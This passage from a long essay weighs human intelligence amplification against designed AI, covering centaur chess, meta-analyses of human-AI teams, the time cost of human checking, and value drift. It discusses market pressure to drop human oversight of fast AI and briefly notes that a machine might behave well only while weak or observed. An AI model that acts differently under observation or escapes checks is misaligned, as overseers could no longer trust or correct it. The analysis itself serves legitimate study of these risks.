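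Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced "advanced chess" in June 1998 in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer's help. They won two games each and drew two, according to The Independent, and Kasparov won a fast play-off game without computers. Polhill (1998), in the newspaper column *Chess*, called the match "utterly futile" and found decent chess only in the play-off. The Independent also reported that Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format a year later. Every side in these matches had both a grandmaster and a computer, so the scores cannot show whether the grandmaster added anything.

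Freestyle tournaments provided better evidence, because people could enter with any help they liked and machines could enter alone. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament in June 2005. They beat a grandmaster and his strong partner 2.5–1.5 in the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were about 1,000 points stronger. They used three computers and four chess programs. Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). A four-game final is a small sample, but the result suggests that skill at running chess programs could make up for being much weaker at chess.

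Two years later, a machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came only sixth in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that the winners were Vasik Rajlich, who had written a leading engine, and his wife Iweta, an international master.

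The most detailed figures come from a 2014 event with 30 invited players, which Arno Nickel directed. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the score between "centaurs", as players call human-computer teams, and engines playing alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, the centaurs led 53.5–42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They had White more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Against one private engine on very powerful hardware they scored only 50%, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws, so their whole lead came from games against the other engines. Players also chose their own hardware, so the tournament was not a controlled comparison.

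Nickel thought that people helped by choosing promising strategies, comparing engines that disagreed and exploiting the known weaknesses of an opposing engine. But they also took longer over their moves and made mistakes in operating the software. In one game Erdogan Günes, playing Black, missed a winning queen check because he trusted his engines, which rated the position as a draw. His opponent noticed the move while one of the opponent's engines was analysing it. In later tests, the engine Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and Houdini took 80 minutes before it began to rank the move first. A person who knew where to look could still greatly shorten an engine's search, but faster hardware and better engines would reduce that advantage.

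*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), by the winner of the 32nd world championship, reports that people now struggle to make a difference even in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, so human slowness is little handicap. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. An earlier champion had finished with 12 more wins than losses. Strong events now regularly end without a single win.

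Edwards thought humans' main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring within a fixed pawn structure, where a plan might extend further than an engine could foresee. In the championship final he spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to advance one pawn. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, enough for a player to claim a draw, so he tried another plan and drew anyway. The lack of wins does not prove that people contribute nothing. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many players suspect, two nearly perfect teams will draw whether people or engines found the moves. But then there is almost nothing left for a person to improve.

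One of the human's main jobs in centaur chess was to decide which engine to follow when their advice conflicted. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), software has also taken over that job. This is close to what Krueger expected for art. Without a machine, even the best humans are far behind. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in very fast games, although it started each game a knight down.

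avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on a prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful human-machine combination would last more than ten years before the humans became a liability. Chess itself fits this limit poorly, since centaurs were still ahead in 2014, 16 years after the León match. A commenter also objected to generalising from games with limited options and full information. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed measure of success, both of which make it easier to automate than most work.

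### Experiments on human-AI teams

Controlled experiments cover a wider range of tasks. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, corrected for small samples.

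On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When the person was better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AI. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and together they were 90 per cent accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. This ability mattered a great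 deal because the human made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed.

Some results were more hopeful than the average. Teams did worse on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) but seemed to do better when creating open-ended content (g = 0.19), although the second figure could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect for experiments from 2022–23 alone. That left open the possibility that newer systems would make better partners.

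Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since tested this possibility on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in their earlier review. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the larger loss is not good evidence that teams are getting worse. Only 171 comparisons included the AI alone, and AI agents did most of the reviewing, with small checks by the researchers. Still, the newer review gives no sign that generative AI has removed the problem.

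People may gain little from using a machine, even one that outperforms them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment on diagnostic reasoning that Goh and colleagues published in 2024. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for doctors without it and 92 for GPT-4 alone.

Better working methods might recover some of the loss. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies where people and AI did different parts of a task, though this was a correlation across studies rather than a test of the method. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people in such studies have too little chance to learn, so they cannot adapt how they work with the AI. The freestyle tournaments lend this some support, since Nickel recalled that between 2005 and 2008 centaurs had a clearer advantage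 in events that let them prepare for known opponents. But learning when to override a machine becomes less useful as the machine makes fewer mistakes, and people have to relearn this whenever a new version makes different ones.

### Setting the goal without improving the result

A person can set a goal without improving the performance. A patient, for example, can decide which risks an operation is worth without improving the surgeon's technique. This difference is hard to see in chess because the rules set the goal, so the human partner can contribute only better moves. Premise 3 requires people to keep choosing the direction and correcting it, so their declining value in chess or diagnosis does not refute the premise.

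Most of the experiments measured performance on a goal the researchers had chosen. A person who overrode the AI for a reason the score did not measure would appear to have made the team worse. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted that beating the unaided human can be a sensible standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values. In those cases, a team that scores below the AI alone may still be the better choice.

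However, directing a machine takes some of the same abilities as contributing to its work. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right about the hotel reviews, people are worst at recognising a machine's mistakes in the tasks where it outperforms them. They would still know what they wanted but could not reliably tell whether they were getting it. That weakens the division of labour in which the human part of a combined mind supplies the goals.

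Krueger's idea for Sims's program has a different problem. Once the program has learned a person's taste, it can serve that taste without asking her again. The goal still comes from her, but if her taste changes, the program will keep pursuing the old one until somebody checks. In 2010 Vinge argued that even superhuman machines should welcome ordinary humans as "the all-purpose backup", because disasters can happen to any kind of being. People might survive in that role, but they would not direct the machines.

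### The cost of human checking

Even a person who checks well takes time. Suppose a machine does a job in 10 seconds and a person then spends 60 seconds checking the result. The check makes the job take seven times as long, 70 seconds instead of 10. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the check makes the job take 61 times as long, 61 seconds instead of one, although the person is no slower than before.

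A check of *h* seconds on a job that takes the machine *T* seconds multiplies the total time by 1 + *h*/*T*, which grows without limit as *T* shrinks. A faster machine still shortens the checked job, but never to less than the length of the check. If the check takes 60 seconds and the machine takes 10, making the machine ten times faster shortens the total by only 13 per cent, from 70 seconds to 61.

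A firm could hire more checkers, but it would need 60 people working continuously to check every job from the faster machine, which finishes 3,600 an hour, compared with six for the slower machine. Each customer would still wait 61 seconds. If rivals sold unchecked work of similar quality and customers cared mainly about speed or price, the firm would be under pressure to stop checking.

The pressure is weaker where mistakes are serious. If one job in a hundred goes wrong and each failure takes two hours to repair, a 60-second check that catches every failure saves an average of 72 seconds per job. But if the machine improves until only one job in two hundred goes wrong, the check saves 36 seconds, which is less time than it takes. It might still be worth doing if a rare failure would be irreversible, but a firm may not count harm to other people.

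The 1993 panel disagreed about how far competition would go, though none of them offered evidence. Moravec expected companies to automate everything "from the president to the research department", and then the factory floor and the sales force. The companies would pay taxes to support people, who would be "out of the game". Krueger asked what would force the companies to compete, since corporations were already so interlocked. Moravec granted that restraint might suit everyone in a closed market, but thought the companies that expanded most would dominate once new territory opened up, for example in space. Vinge added that the first successful robots would probably come from makers who had a reason to make them competitive.

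Vinge's argument against bans leads to a similar conclusion. If competition would defeat a ban, a rule requiring slow human checks should be just as hard to maintain, because dropping the checks is itself an advance in automation. The reasoning that supports premise 1 therefore weakens premise 3. Someone who thinks governments could enforce human checks has less reason to think they could not enforce a ban, although checks would be easier to accept because they preserve most of the technology's benefits.

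People could reduce the delay by checking less often or by giving the checker better tools. The average times per job would be:

| Arrangement | Slower machine | Faster machine |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| 60-second check of every job | 70 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 60-second check of one job in ten | 16 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 6-second check of every job | 16 seconds | 7 seconds |

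Checking a random sample of jobs works well for common faults. If 5 per cent of jobs share a defect, a person who checks 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. She would probably miss a single disastrous action, so sampling is much less useful there. The share of jobs checked also has to shrink as machines speed up. If checking can at most double the average time per job, she could check one job in six from the slower machine but only one in 60 from the faster one. A program could pick out the most suspicious jobs for her, but she would then depend on the program's selection.

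Amplifying the checker avoids leaving jobs unexamined, but the amplification has to keep pace with the machine. Even when the checker becomes ten times faster and needs only six seconds per check, the faster machine's work still takes seven times as long as it would unchecked, the same ratio as at the start. If she reaches that speed by letting an AI do most of the examination, she still has to decide when to believe it. *Confirmation bias* treats people's tendency to favour what they already believe as a challenge for "scalable oversight", the effort to let people supervise AI on work they could not easily judge unaided.

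Setting goals in advance takes far less time than checking results. If a person spends ten minutes writing instructions for 10,000 jobs, that adds 0.06 seconds per job, a delay that even the faster machine's owner could easily accept. Competition may therefore leave people in charge of goals long after it has removed them from the work itself. But instructions written in advance depend on how well the writer foresees what could go wrong. The faster machine would finish all 10,000 jobs in less than three hours, and if nobody looked at the results before then, a badly stated goal would affect every job.

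## Whether superhuman people would be humane

When people write goals for machines that work too fast to check, the outcome depends heavily on what those people want. Premise 4 of the argument for amplification is that the people in control are humane, or at least more humane than a designed mind would be. Vinge gave two reasons to doubt this when he withdrew his hope of a clearly safer path. Amplifying individuals might give a few people power over everyone else, and people inherit dispositions that make them treat rivals as mortal enemies.

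Unequal power and violent dispositions could each arise without the other. Even if everyone in an enhanced elite were kind, unaltered people would have no way to protect themselves if that changed. People who all became equally powerful could still destroy one another in a war. The worst case combines the two problems, because violent people do the most harm when nobody can resist them.

### An elite of amplified people

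In the text that NASA printed, Vinge credited an unnamed informal reviewer with pointing out that amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He thanked John Carroll and Howard Davidson for discussing the draft with him, but did not say whether either had raised the point. He left the reviewer out of the magazine version later in 1993 and the annotated essay of 2013, so the objection appears in those versions as his own opinion.

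Vinge gave the danger of an amplified elite a single sentence, so the steps leading to it have to come from elsewhere. Amplification would presumably reach some people before others, since new technology is usually scarce and expensive. Those people would get better at making money, doing research or fighting, and could use that advantage to obtain the next improvement sooner and perhaps to keep it from others. After enough rounds of this, unaltered people could no longer refuse anything the elite decided.

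An early advantage might not last. Rich people bought the first mobile phones, but owning a phone did not help them much in making a better one, and phones soon became cheap. An elite would keep its advantage longer if each improvement helped its owners get the next, as Engelbart intended his programmers' tools to do.

Vinge also described an elite that would form without any amplification. In the talk that NASA printed, he said tools such as symbolic mathematics programs were already taking over low-level drudgery, leaving the truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He expected real technological unemployment to follow. People whose work nobody needs cannot threaten to stop working, so they would have lost one source of influence before anyone was amplified.

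A milder form of the worry came up at the symposium itself. Tim Sarver-Verhey's notes on Vinge's workshop, which NASA printed with the papers, describe a discussion of whether an "information division" might open up between universities, government and industry, which were coming to depend on computer networks, and the general public, which used them much less. Vinge and another participant, Peter Michaels, answered that the public's access to the Internet and influence on it were growing, and gave the Cleveland Freenet, a local public network, as an example.

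They were right about access, since most of the world's people now use the Internet. But a network is unusually easy to share because it becomes more useful to its existing users as others join, which gives them a reason to welcome newcomers. An amplified mind may be valuable partly because other people lack one, as with an advantage in trading or war, and its owner would then have a reason to stop others from getting one. Lower prices also would not give adults the connections that engineers have to place while a brain is forming.

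By 1998 Vinge was less reassuring. In his replies to commentators on the Singularity, he suggested that the division between rich and poor countries would matter less than before, but that something like a third world might spread through every country, "perhaps even city block by city block". He expected acute social strains if it did. He also thought latecomers would lose the advantage they had sometimes gained when leaders were reluctant to scrap expensive equipment. He expected new technology to be so much better, and so easy to install, that the leaders would replace their equipment anyway.

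The commentator Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, thought that people who went beyond the human level would still have to deal with everyone else to command physical power. If he was right, unaltered people could bargain. Vinge disagreed because he found it plausible that the new beings would quickly build what they needed and rely little on "the stay-behinds". Neither gave a timetable. A few years of dependence might be enough for unaltered people to negotiate lasting protections, but only if the new beings later felt bound by them.

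### Evolutionary baggage

Vinge also had doubts about what amplified people would be like. In his 1993 talk, he said that millions of years of evolution make us "regard competition in a deadly light". He thought that much of this deadliness might no longer be necessary, because losers today copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a rival can imitate the rival or go to work for him, whereas an ancestor who lost a fight over food might have starved. If people still react to competition as though losing could kill them, an amplified person could use superhuman force in a dispute that a merger would have settled.

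Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, developed the remark about losers into an alternative to the usual picture of evolution as a contest in which one creature succeeds at another's expense. Bacteria compete and consume one another, but they also exchange genetic material across a very wide range of types, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. He compared bacteria to a library holding some four billion years of answers. Corporations are similar, since few people die when a company fails and its knowledge can pass to others. He hoped that a worldwide network of superhuman minds would compete in the same way.

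This is encouraging about some kinds of successor, but less so about amplified individuals. Vinge thought that evolution among animals is painful because animals have a strong sense of where the self ends and others begin. In his network those boundaries would be weak, and minds would merge and divide as their work required. A person with an implant would start with an animal's strong sense of self. The comparison with corporations is also flawed, because a takeover can preserve everything a company knows while its staff lose their jobs. Similarly, unaltered people's knowledge could survive without them, which would be a poor substitute for surviving themselves.

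In September 2005 Vinge credited the argument about baggage to a friend, Mike Gannis, without saying whether Gannis was also the 1993 reviewer. In Vinge's paraphrase, Gannis said that people carry a bloody cargo at the back of their brains that "may be unnecessary and suicidal in our present circumstances", and that machines designed from scratch could be much less inclined to destruction. Gannis added that if people did turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge called the objection valid, except for that last claim, and said that any analysis of amplification should consider the danger.

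The joke describes a real difficulty, because if everyone trusts only himself to be first, everyone has a reason to hurry, including people who would have preferred that nobody went first. A decent person may race because he fears what a worse one would do, and the worse one may sincerely fear the same about him. In Vinge's arms race, two states reason the same way. In his 1998 replies, Vinge added that each side would believe the first to succeed would win the final victory, and that the risks they took in the last hours could cause "a real extinction event".

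Vinge's wording and Gannis's suggest different kinds of baggage. *Regarding* competition as deadly sounds like a mistaken belief, which greater intelligence might correct. An amplified executive could see more clearly than we do that she has nothing to fear from losing a contract. Being destructively *inclined* sounds more like a desire, which greater intelligence would help someone satisfy. Vinge did not separate the two, and human violence probably involves both, but the baggage would be much less worrying if it were mostly beliefs.

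Whether the person was humane would also matter less if the human part of an amplified mind did not control the rest. Vinge speculated in 1998 that a superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person, which would make decisions using what countless unconscious parts sent to it. Such a mind would seem much like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. David Brin's division of labour, in which the human part supplies the goals, is similar. A human being in control of such a mind could use all of its abilities to pursue old rivalries. Premise 3, that the human part stays in control, therefore makes premise 4 more important, because human control is good news only if the person in control is humane.

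Vinge did not estimate how often the inherited dispositions override everything else in a person. Most people compete all their lives without killing anyone, but they do so among others of roughly equal strength, under courts and police that can restrain them. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what they would do without those limits.

### Whether Vinge's remedies would work

Vinge answered Gannis in 2005 with two proposals. He wanted public research on amplification "much encouraged", although nobody could ban secret military work on it. He also thought the more people who could benefit from the research, the better. He offered both proposals as ways to reduce the danger from evolutionary baggage, but they seem better suited to preventing an elite from forming.

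Public research would reduce a secret laboratory's lead, but it would also help the laboratory finish sooner. Suppose that superhuman amplification takes ten steps and that the laboratory can complete one a year. Working alone, it would finish in ten years, with everyone else ten steps behind. Now suppose that public researchers also complete one step a year, always a different one from the laboratory's, and publish the results. The laboratory could use their work and finish in five years, with the public five steps behind.

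How much public research helps by reducing an elite's lead depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a soft takeoff lasting decades, public researchers might catch up while their help still mattered. In a hard takeoff lasting 100 hours, being five years behind would be as bad as being ten years behind. Public research is therefore a good remedy for an elite mainly in a soft takeoff, which Vinge already considered safer.

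Publishing results would not change anyone's inherited dispositions, but it might give people less reason to act on them. Rivals who can read each other's results have less reason to fear a surprise. However, Vinge had conceded that secret programmes would continue, and a government that saw rapid progress in public might conclude that its enemy had gone further in secret. Publication would be more useful for finding out what amplification does to people. Independent researchers could compare users before and after an enhancement and warn others if it made users more ruthless.

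Spreading the benefits of amplification widely is a stronger answer to the problem of a superhuman elite if those benefits include amplification itself. People who receive only the products of amplified minds, such as better medicine, might live much longer and still have no say in how amplified people treat them. If most people are amplified to a similar degree, no small group has power over them all.

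But wide amplification could make the danger from baggage worse. If one person in a thousand would use superhuman abilities to kill on a large scale, a group of 12 would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of including such a person, while a population of a million would include about a thousand. People who wanted to stop them would heavily outnumber them, so the result would depend on whether defence is easier than attack. If amplified police can contain amplified murderers, spreading the power is safer. If one person can do irreparable damage before anybody reacts, a small, carefully chosen group might be safer, even though it would be an elite.

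Vinge warned in 1998 that smaller groups might come to use weapons of mass destruction, and he thought the relative peace of the 1990s might be a short pause. He did not connect this with intelligence amplification, but people who can design weapons more easily presumably need fewer helpers and less money to carry out an attack.

Vinge favoured wide participation partly for fairness and partly because he believed in the wisdom of humanity as a whole, which he thought technology could draw on a little at a time. Large groups can judge better than their members when the members' mistakes are independent. If each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they share a bias that lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time, and adding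 voters will make the result worse. Vinge described evolutionary baggage as common to all humans, so adding people will not average it out.

Wide participation can restrain selfish ambition without making anybody less selfish. If a hundred people each want to rule the world, ninety-nine will oppose any one of them. But wide participation does not protect against hostility that the participants share. If amplified people came to despise unaltered people, a vote among the amplified would not correct that hostility, however many took part.

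Including everybody would not be enough. In the NASA text, Vinge gave the example of an Internet that wakes up together with all mankind, an egalitarian result that could still be a nightmare. He cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a group mind has absorbed the people of Earth. They all take part in it equally, but they can no longer leave or object.

In his 2010 talk, Vinge added that abrupt amplification would not be especially safe, because he thought humans were too bloody-minded. A slow pace would give courts, rivals and customers time to respond to the first signs of abuse. It could also make growing inequality harder to notice. If amplified people became 10 per cent more capable each year and everyone else 5 per cent, no single year would look like a takeover, but after 50 years the ratio between their capabilities would have grown about tenfold.

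Vinge wrote in 1998 that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one, but he expected it to be extremely fast. By 2010 he accepted that amplification could be gradual, but he didn't say what would keep it gradual. In an arms race, each side would have a strong reason to take the next step early, and the bloody-mindedness that makes an abrupt transition dangerous would also make one more likely.

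### A designed mind in comparison

Vinge expressed his doubt about evolutionary baggage partly by comparing evolved minds with designed ones. In the NASA text, he said that a creature built from scratch "might possibly" turn out far kinder than one whose "kernel" came from "fang and talon". The kernel is the central part of a computer's operating system and controls the rest, so he was apparently imagining a mostly artificial mind with inherited motives at its core. He was cautious about the designed creature, and his only reason for optimism was that its makers could leave out the deadliness.

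Evolution gave people affection for their children and sympathy for the injured along with their readiness to fight. A designed mind would inherit none of these. It would have no kindness unless somebody succeeded in putting it there, whereas a human being normally starts with some.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, accepted both halves of this reply. In 2001 his publisher, the Singularity Institute, announced on the Extropians' list a long text of his with sections titled "Selfishness is an evolved trait" and "Reinventing retaliation". A person who is hit can be expected to get angry, but a mind without that evolved emotion might hit back only if it worked out that doing so served some other purpose. This supports Vinge's suggestion that a machine could lack our worst dispositions.

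But an AI without malice that did not care about people might still do them great harm, as a builder does to the ants on a building site. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe the design features and mental architecture needed to produce a benevolent AI. He expected human and machine psychology to differ in ways that depend partly on the designers' decisions. He asked whether an AI would be "safe or uncaring" as well as whether it would be helpful or hostile.

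In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky warned against using our own minds to predict how machines will behave. That method works on other people because their brains are similar to ours. Applied to a machine, it can lead someone to expect human resentment or human decency where there is neither. He argued that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, since it might have another use for the atoms in their bodies. He also saw no reason for AI to stop improving at the human level, so designers who had left out kindness might have little time to discover and correct their mistake.

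The comparison thus depends on how likely an amplified person is to stay humane and how likely designers are to make a humane machine. Vinge's argument is a reason to lower the first probability, and Yudkowsky's is a reason to lower the second unless somebody solves a hard technical problem. Neither argument is enough to tell which is higher. The answer could also change, because designers may learn from their failures, while people's inherited dispositions change very slowly unless someone deliberately alters them.

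A designed mind would also have human makers. If it obeyed them, it would act on their rivalries, and its own lack of malice would protect nobody. A general with an obedient superhuman machine has much the same power as a general who is superhuman himself. Vinge's comparison therefore favours the machine only if it has good motives of its own and can refuse its owners. Many people would reasonably fear such a machine too, since they could not correct it if its motives turned out to be bad.

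Vinge also assumed that the makers would deliberately design the mind. In 1998, however, he treated the rise of unpredictable, biological methods of building software as a sign that the Singularity was coming, and thought that animal terms might soon best describe the most powerful systems. Systems bred in competition with one another could develop aggression of their own. By his own forecast, then, the most likely machine might lack the clean start on which his comparison depended. Companies now make their most capable AI systems largely by training neural networks on human writing. Nobody writes out the motives of such a system line by line, and the writing it learns from contains human quarrels as well as kindness.

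### Human motives as a starting point

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defended human minds as a starting point, with reservations. He distinguished human-based AI, which includes enhanced people and emulated brains, from other AI. He expected human-based systems to have much the same basic values as the people they came from, and so to offer a chance of a world that broadly fits human values. These systems would probably inherit the imperfections of human values, but he thought we at least understand those imperfections well.

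One answer to Vinge's fear of fang and talon is that we already know a good deal about human ambition and cruelty, and have laws and institutions to deal with them. Nobody has comparable experience with the faults of a newly designed mind. But this familiarity is less useful if the remedies stop working. People have long restrained ambitious rulers by outnumbering them, outliving them or withholding their labour, and none of these is certain to work against someone far more intelligent who does not age and has machines to do the work.

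Chalmers also noted that the same basic values can lead to different behaviour in a new situation. His example was self-preservation, which might lead emulated people to value emulations more highly than other people do. Amplified people could become partial to one another in the same way, which would produce an elite with its own interests even if nobody in it had become crueller.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated augmentation as one of four ways to give a superintelligent system acceptable motives. The other three are specifying its goals directly, limiting its ambitions, and giving it a procedure for working out what it should value. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and increasing its intelligence. He thought this would look more attractive the more people despaired of the alternatives, because getting a machine's motives right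 at the first attempt would be very difficult.

Bostrom then cautioned that human motives, a complicated and poorly understood product of evolution, might not survive a great increase in intelligence. Biological enhancement might subtly alter motivation as a side effect. An imperfect copy of a brain might keep the intellect but lose parts of the personality. Improving an organisation or a network could change how its members treat one another or outsiders. He thought that a mathematically well-specified AI, though strange, might be easier to inspect, and that its makers might even be able to prove some things about how it would behave.

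Such side effects bear on premise 4 apart from the question of how values change as a mind grows. An implant might improve a woman's concentration and also make her less patient with slower people. She would be a poor judge of the change because she would assess it with altered motives, and everyone would be inclined to overlook it because her work had improved.

Small trials would probably miss a rare effect of this kind. If an enhancement made one user in a hundred callous, a trial of 12 people would have about an 89 per cent chance of including no such case. A trial of 1,000 would include about ten, although someone would still have to recognise them. Vinge's preference for public research and gradual improvement makes good sense here because it could reveal a dangerous enhancement while the people who had it were still only slightly more capable than everyone else. A secret laboratory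 that amplified a dozen officers in a week would have too few subjects and too little time to detect the danger.

Sponsors of amplification could try to begin with unusually kind people. They would know the candidates' past conduct, which is more than they would know about a new machine. But the candidates would have had only ordinary power at the time, and the sponsors might value loyalty above kindness. The people most eager to go first might also be among the worst choices. A machine's makers could run copies of it through thousands of trials and erase the failures, but it would be wrong to treat volunteers that way. Trials of either a machine or a person would be misleading if the subject behaved well only while weak or under observation.

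Amplified humans and machines might also fail in different ways. People might survive under an amplified tyrant, who would probably want living subjects, whereas a machine indifferent to people might have no use for them at all. Someone who regards extinction as the worst outcome therefore has a reason to prefer a mind that starts with human motives, even rather bad ones. But Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. An indifferent machine has no reason to make people suffer for the sake of it, whereas humans have sometimes wanted to. Someone who fears lasting cruelty more than extinction therefore has more reason to worry about the evolved aggression in an amplified human mind.

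## Whether an amplified mind would still care about its origins

A kind person could pass every test of character before her amplification and still grow into someone who no longer cared about ordinary people. Premise 5 of the argument for amplification, that the mind stays humane as it grows, rules this out. In 1993 Vinge raised a doubt about this premise that applies even if everything else goes well. It directly follows his best case, in which humans become their own successors and remember their roots. He thought the Singularity would not only displace humanity from centre stage but also contradict "some of our most deeply held notions of being".

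### Growth and fellow-feeling

Vinge's best case included immortality, or at least a life as long as the universe allows. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity could not make use of so much time. After a few thousand years, he said, it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a human being. To live indefinitely, the mind would have to grow, and when it had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

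Vinge did not say why a fixed mind would repeat itself so soon, but he probably meant that a person would run out of new ways to respond to things. The limited number of states a mind can be in cannot be the reason. It does mean the mind must eventually return to one of them, but even a memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ states, enough to avoid an exact repeat for far longer than the universe has existed. His only illustration was Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness", which he called the most chilling picture of the problem he had seen.

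Instead of growing, a person could forget old experiences and enjoy them again, put up with the repetition, or decide to die. But the minds that chose to grow would be the most powerful ones, so their feelings would matter most to everyone else. For the very fast minds that Vinge called weakly superhuman, the problem could arise in a matter of days rather than "a few thousand years."

Vinge asked what fellow-feeling an amplified mind could have with its original self, and did not claim to know the answer. He also said that the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more. If so, it should keep the original's affections, though they might count for less. If a woman amplified at 40 went on to think for 40,000 years, her life before amplification would be about a thousandth of her experience. But its influence need not be that small, since people often stay attached all their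 lives to the family and language of their first few years.

Caring about one's earlier self is also different from caring about other people. A man may be sentimental about his own youth and have no patience with teenagers. The safety of unaltered people depends on how the amplified mind feels about them, so knowing where it came from would not be enough. Vinge's list of things we value that need never be lost includes knowledge, memory and thought, but not affection.

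### A series of acceptable steps

An amplified person who cared about others would have a reason to refuse any change that made her stop caring. But she might stop caring gradually, through a series of small changes. Suppose a doctor begins by giving the interests of unaltered people the same weight as those of amplified people. Each enhancement makes her far more capable but lowers that weight by 2 per cent of its current value. She refuses only enhancements that would lower it by more than 5 per cent, so she accepts every one.

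At the start, she would have rejected any successor who gave ordinary people less than half weight. By the 35th enhancement, she has become one. After 230 enhancements, the weight is below 1 per cent, so she would sacrifice a hundred unaltered people to save one amplified person. Nobody has deceived or forced her, and at each stage she has honestly approved the next.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on every change pushing in the same direction. If each enhancement were equally likely to raise or lower the weight by 2 per cent, a hundred of them would typically move it up or down by about 20 per cent. If all hundred lowered it, only 13 per cent of the original weight would remain. Competition could push the weight steadily down if the enhancements that made people less considerate also made them more successful. Spending nearly all one's time with other amplified people could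 have the same effect.

The doctor could protect herself by comparing each proposed change with where she began instead of where she is now. If she allowed a total loss of 5 per cent, she would have to stop after two enhancements, and less careful people would overtake her. She could instead let unaltered people veto her changes, but they would have to understand what they were judging. In the 1993 panel discussion that NASA printed, Vinge said that people who built even a human-level mind by combining tools and keeping what worked would not understand it, and he compared them to parents, who do not fully understand their children.

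If a mind at the first stage of amplification would disapprove of what it becomes by the last, that does not prove it has gone wrong. A six-year-old might refuse to become an adult who has lost interest in her toys, and nobody thinks the adult has made a mistake. But unaltered people have good reason to side with the six-year-old, because they, like the toys, are what the later mind might stop caring about.

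This reduces the value of starting with a human being, because the doctor's original kindness does little to protect anyone if it has almost no effect after 230 steps. It doesn't favour pure AI, though, because a designed mind would grow too and its values could drift in the same way.

### Copies and mergers

The discussion so far has followed a single mind, but Vinge thought that strongly superhuman minds, which would surpass ours in kind as well as in speed, might not stay separate. They could communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of ego, and the size of a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. He said that AI researchers were already attacking self-awareness as a delusion, and that amplification undercut the importance of the ego in a different way.

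Suppose the doctor copies herself. One copy goes on treating unaltered patients and still gives ordinary people full weight. The other spends years designing engines with amplified colleagues and gives ordinary people half weight. If the two merge and their values average out, the merged mind gives ordinary people 75 per cent weight. But if the engineer makes eight more copies of herself before the merger, the average falls to 55 per cent, even though nobody has argued the doctor out of her view.

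The merged mind might also keep both women's memories but lose their affections. If memory is the test, the doctor has survived, but her patients might reasonably say she hasn't. The claim that "it stays humane" depends on there being a single mind whose values could be checked before and after the merger, and in this case there may be several candidates for that mind or none.

This would make promises difficult. If the doctor had sworn to protect her town and then split into five, three of whom merged with strangers, the town would need to know who still had to protect it. The law addresses a similar problem for companies by specifying who takes over a company's debts after a merger. A duty can therefore outlast the self that took it on if the parties agree in advance who inherits it and someone can enforce the agreement. Unaltered people could help write such an agreement, but it is much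 more doubtful that they could enforce it.

### The example of bacteria

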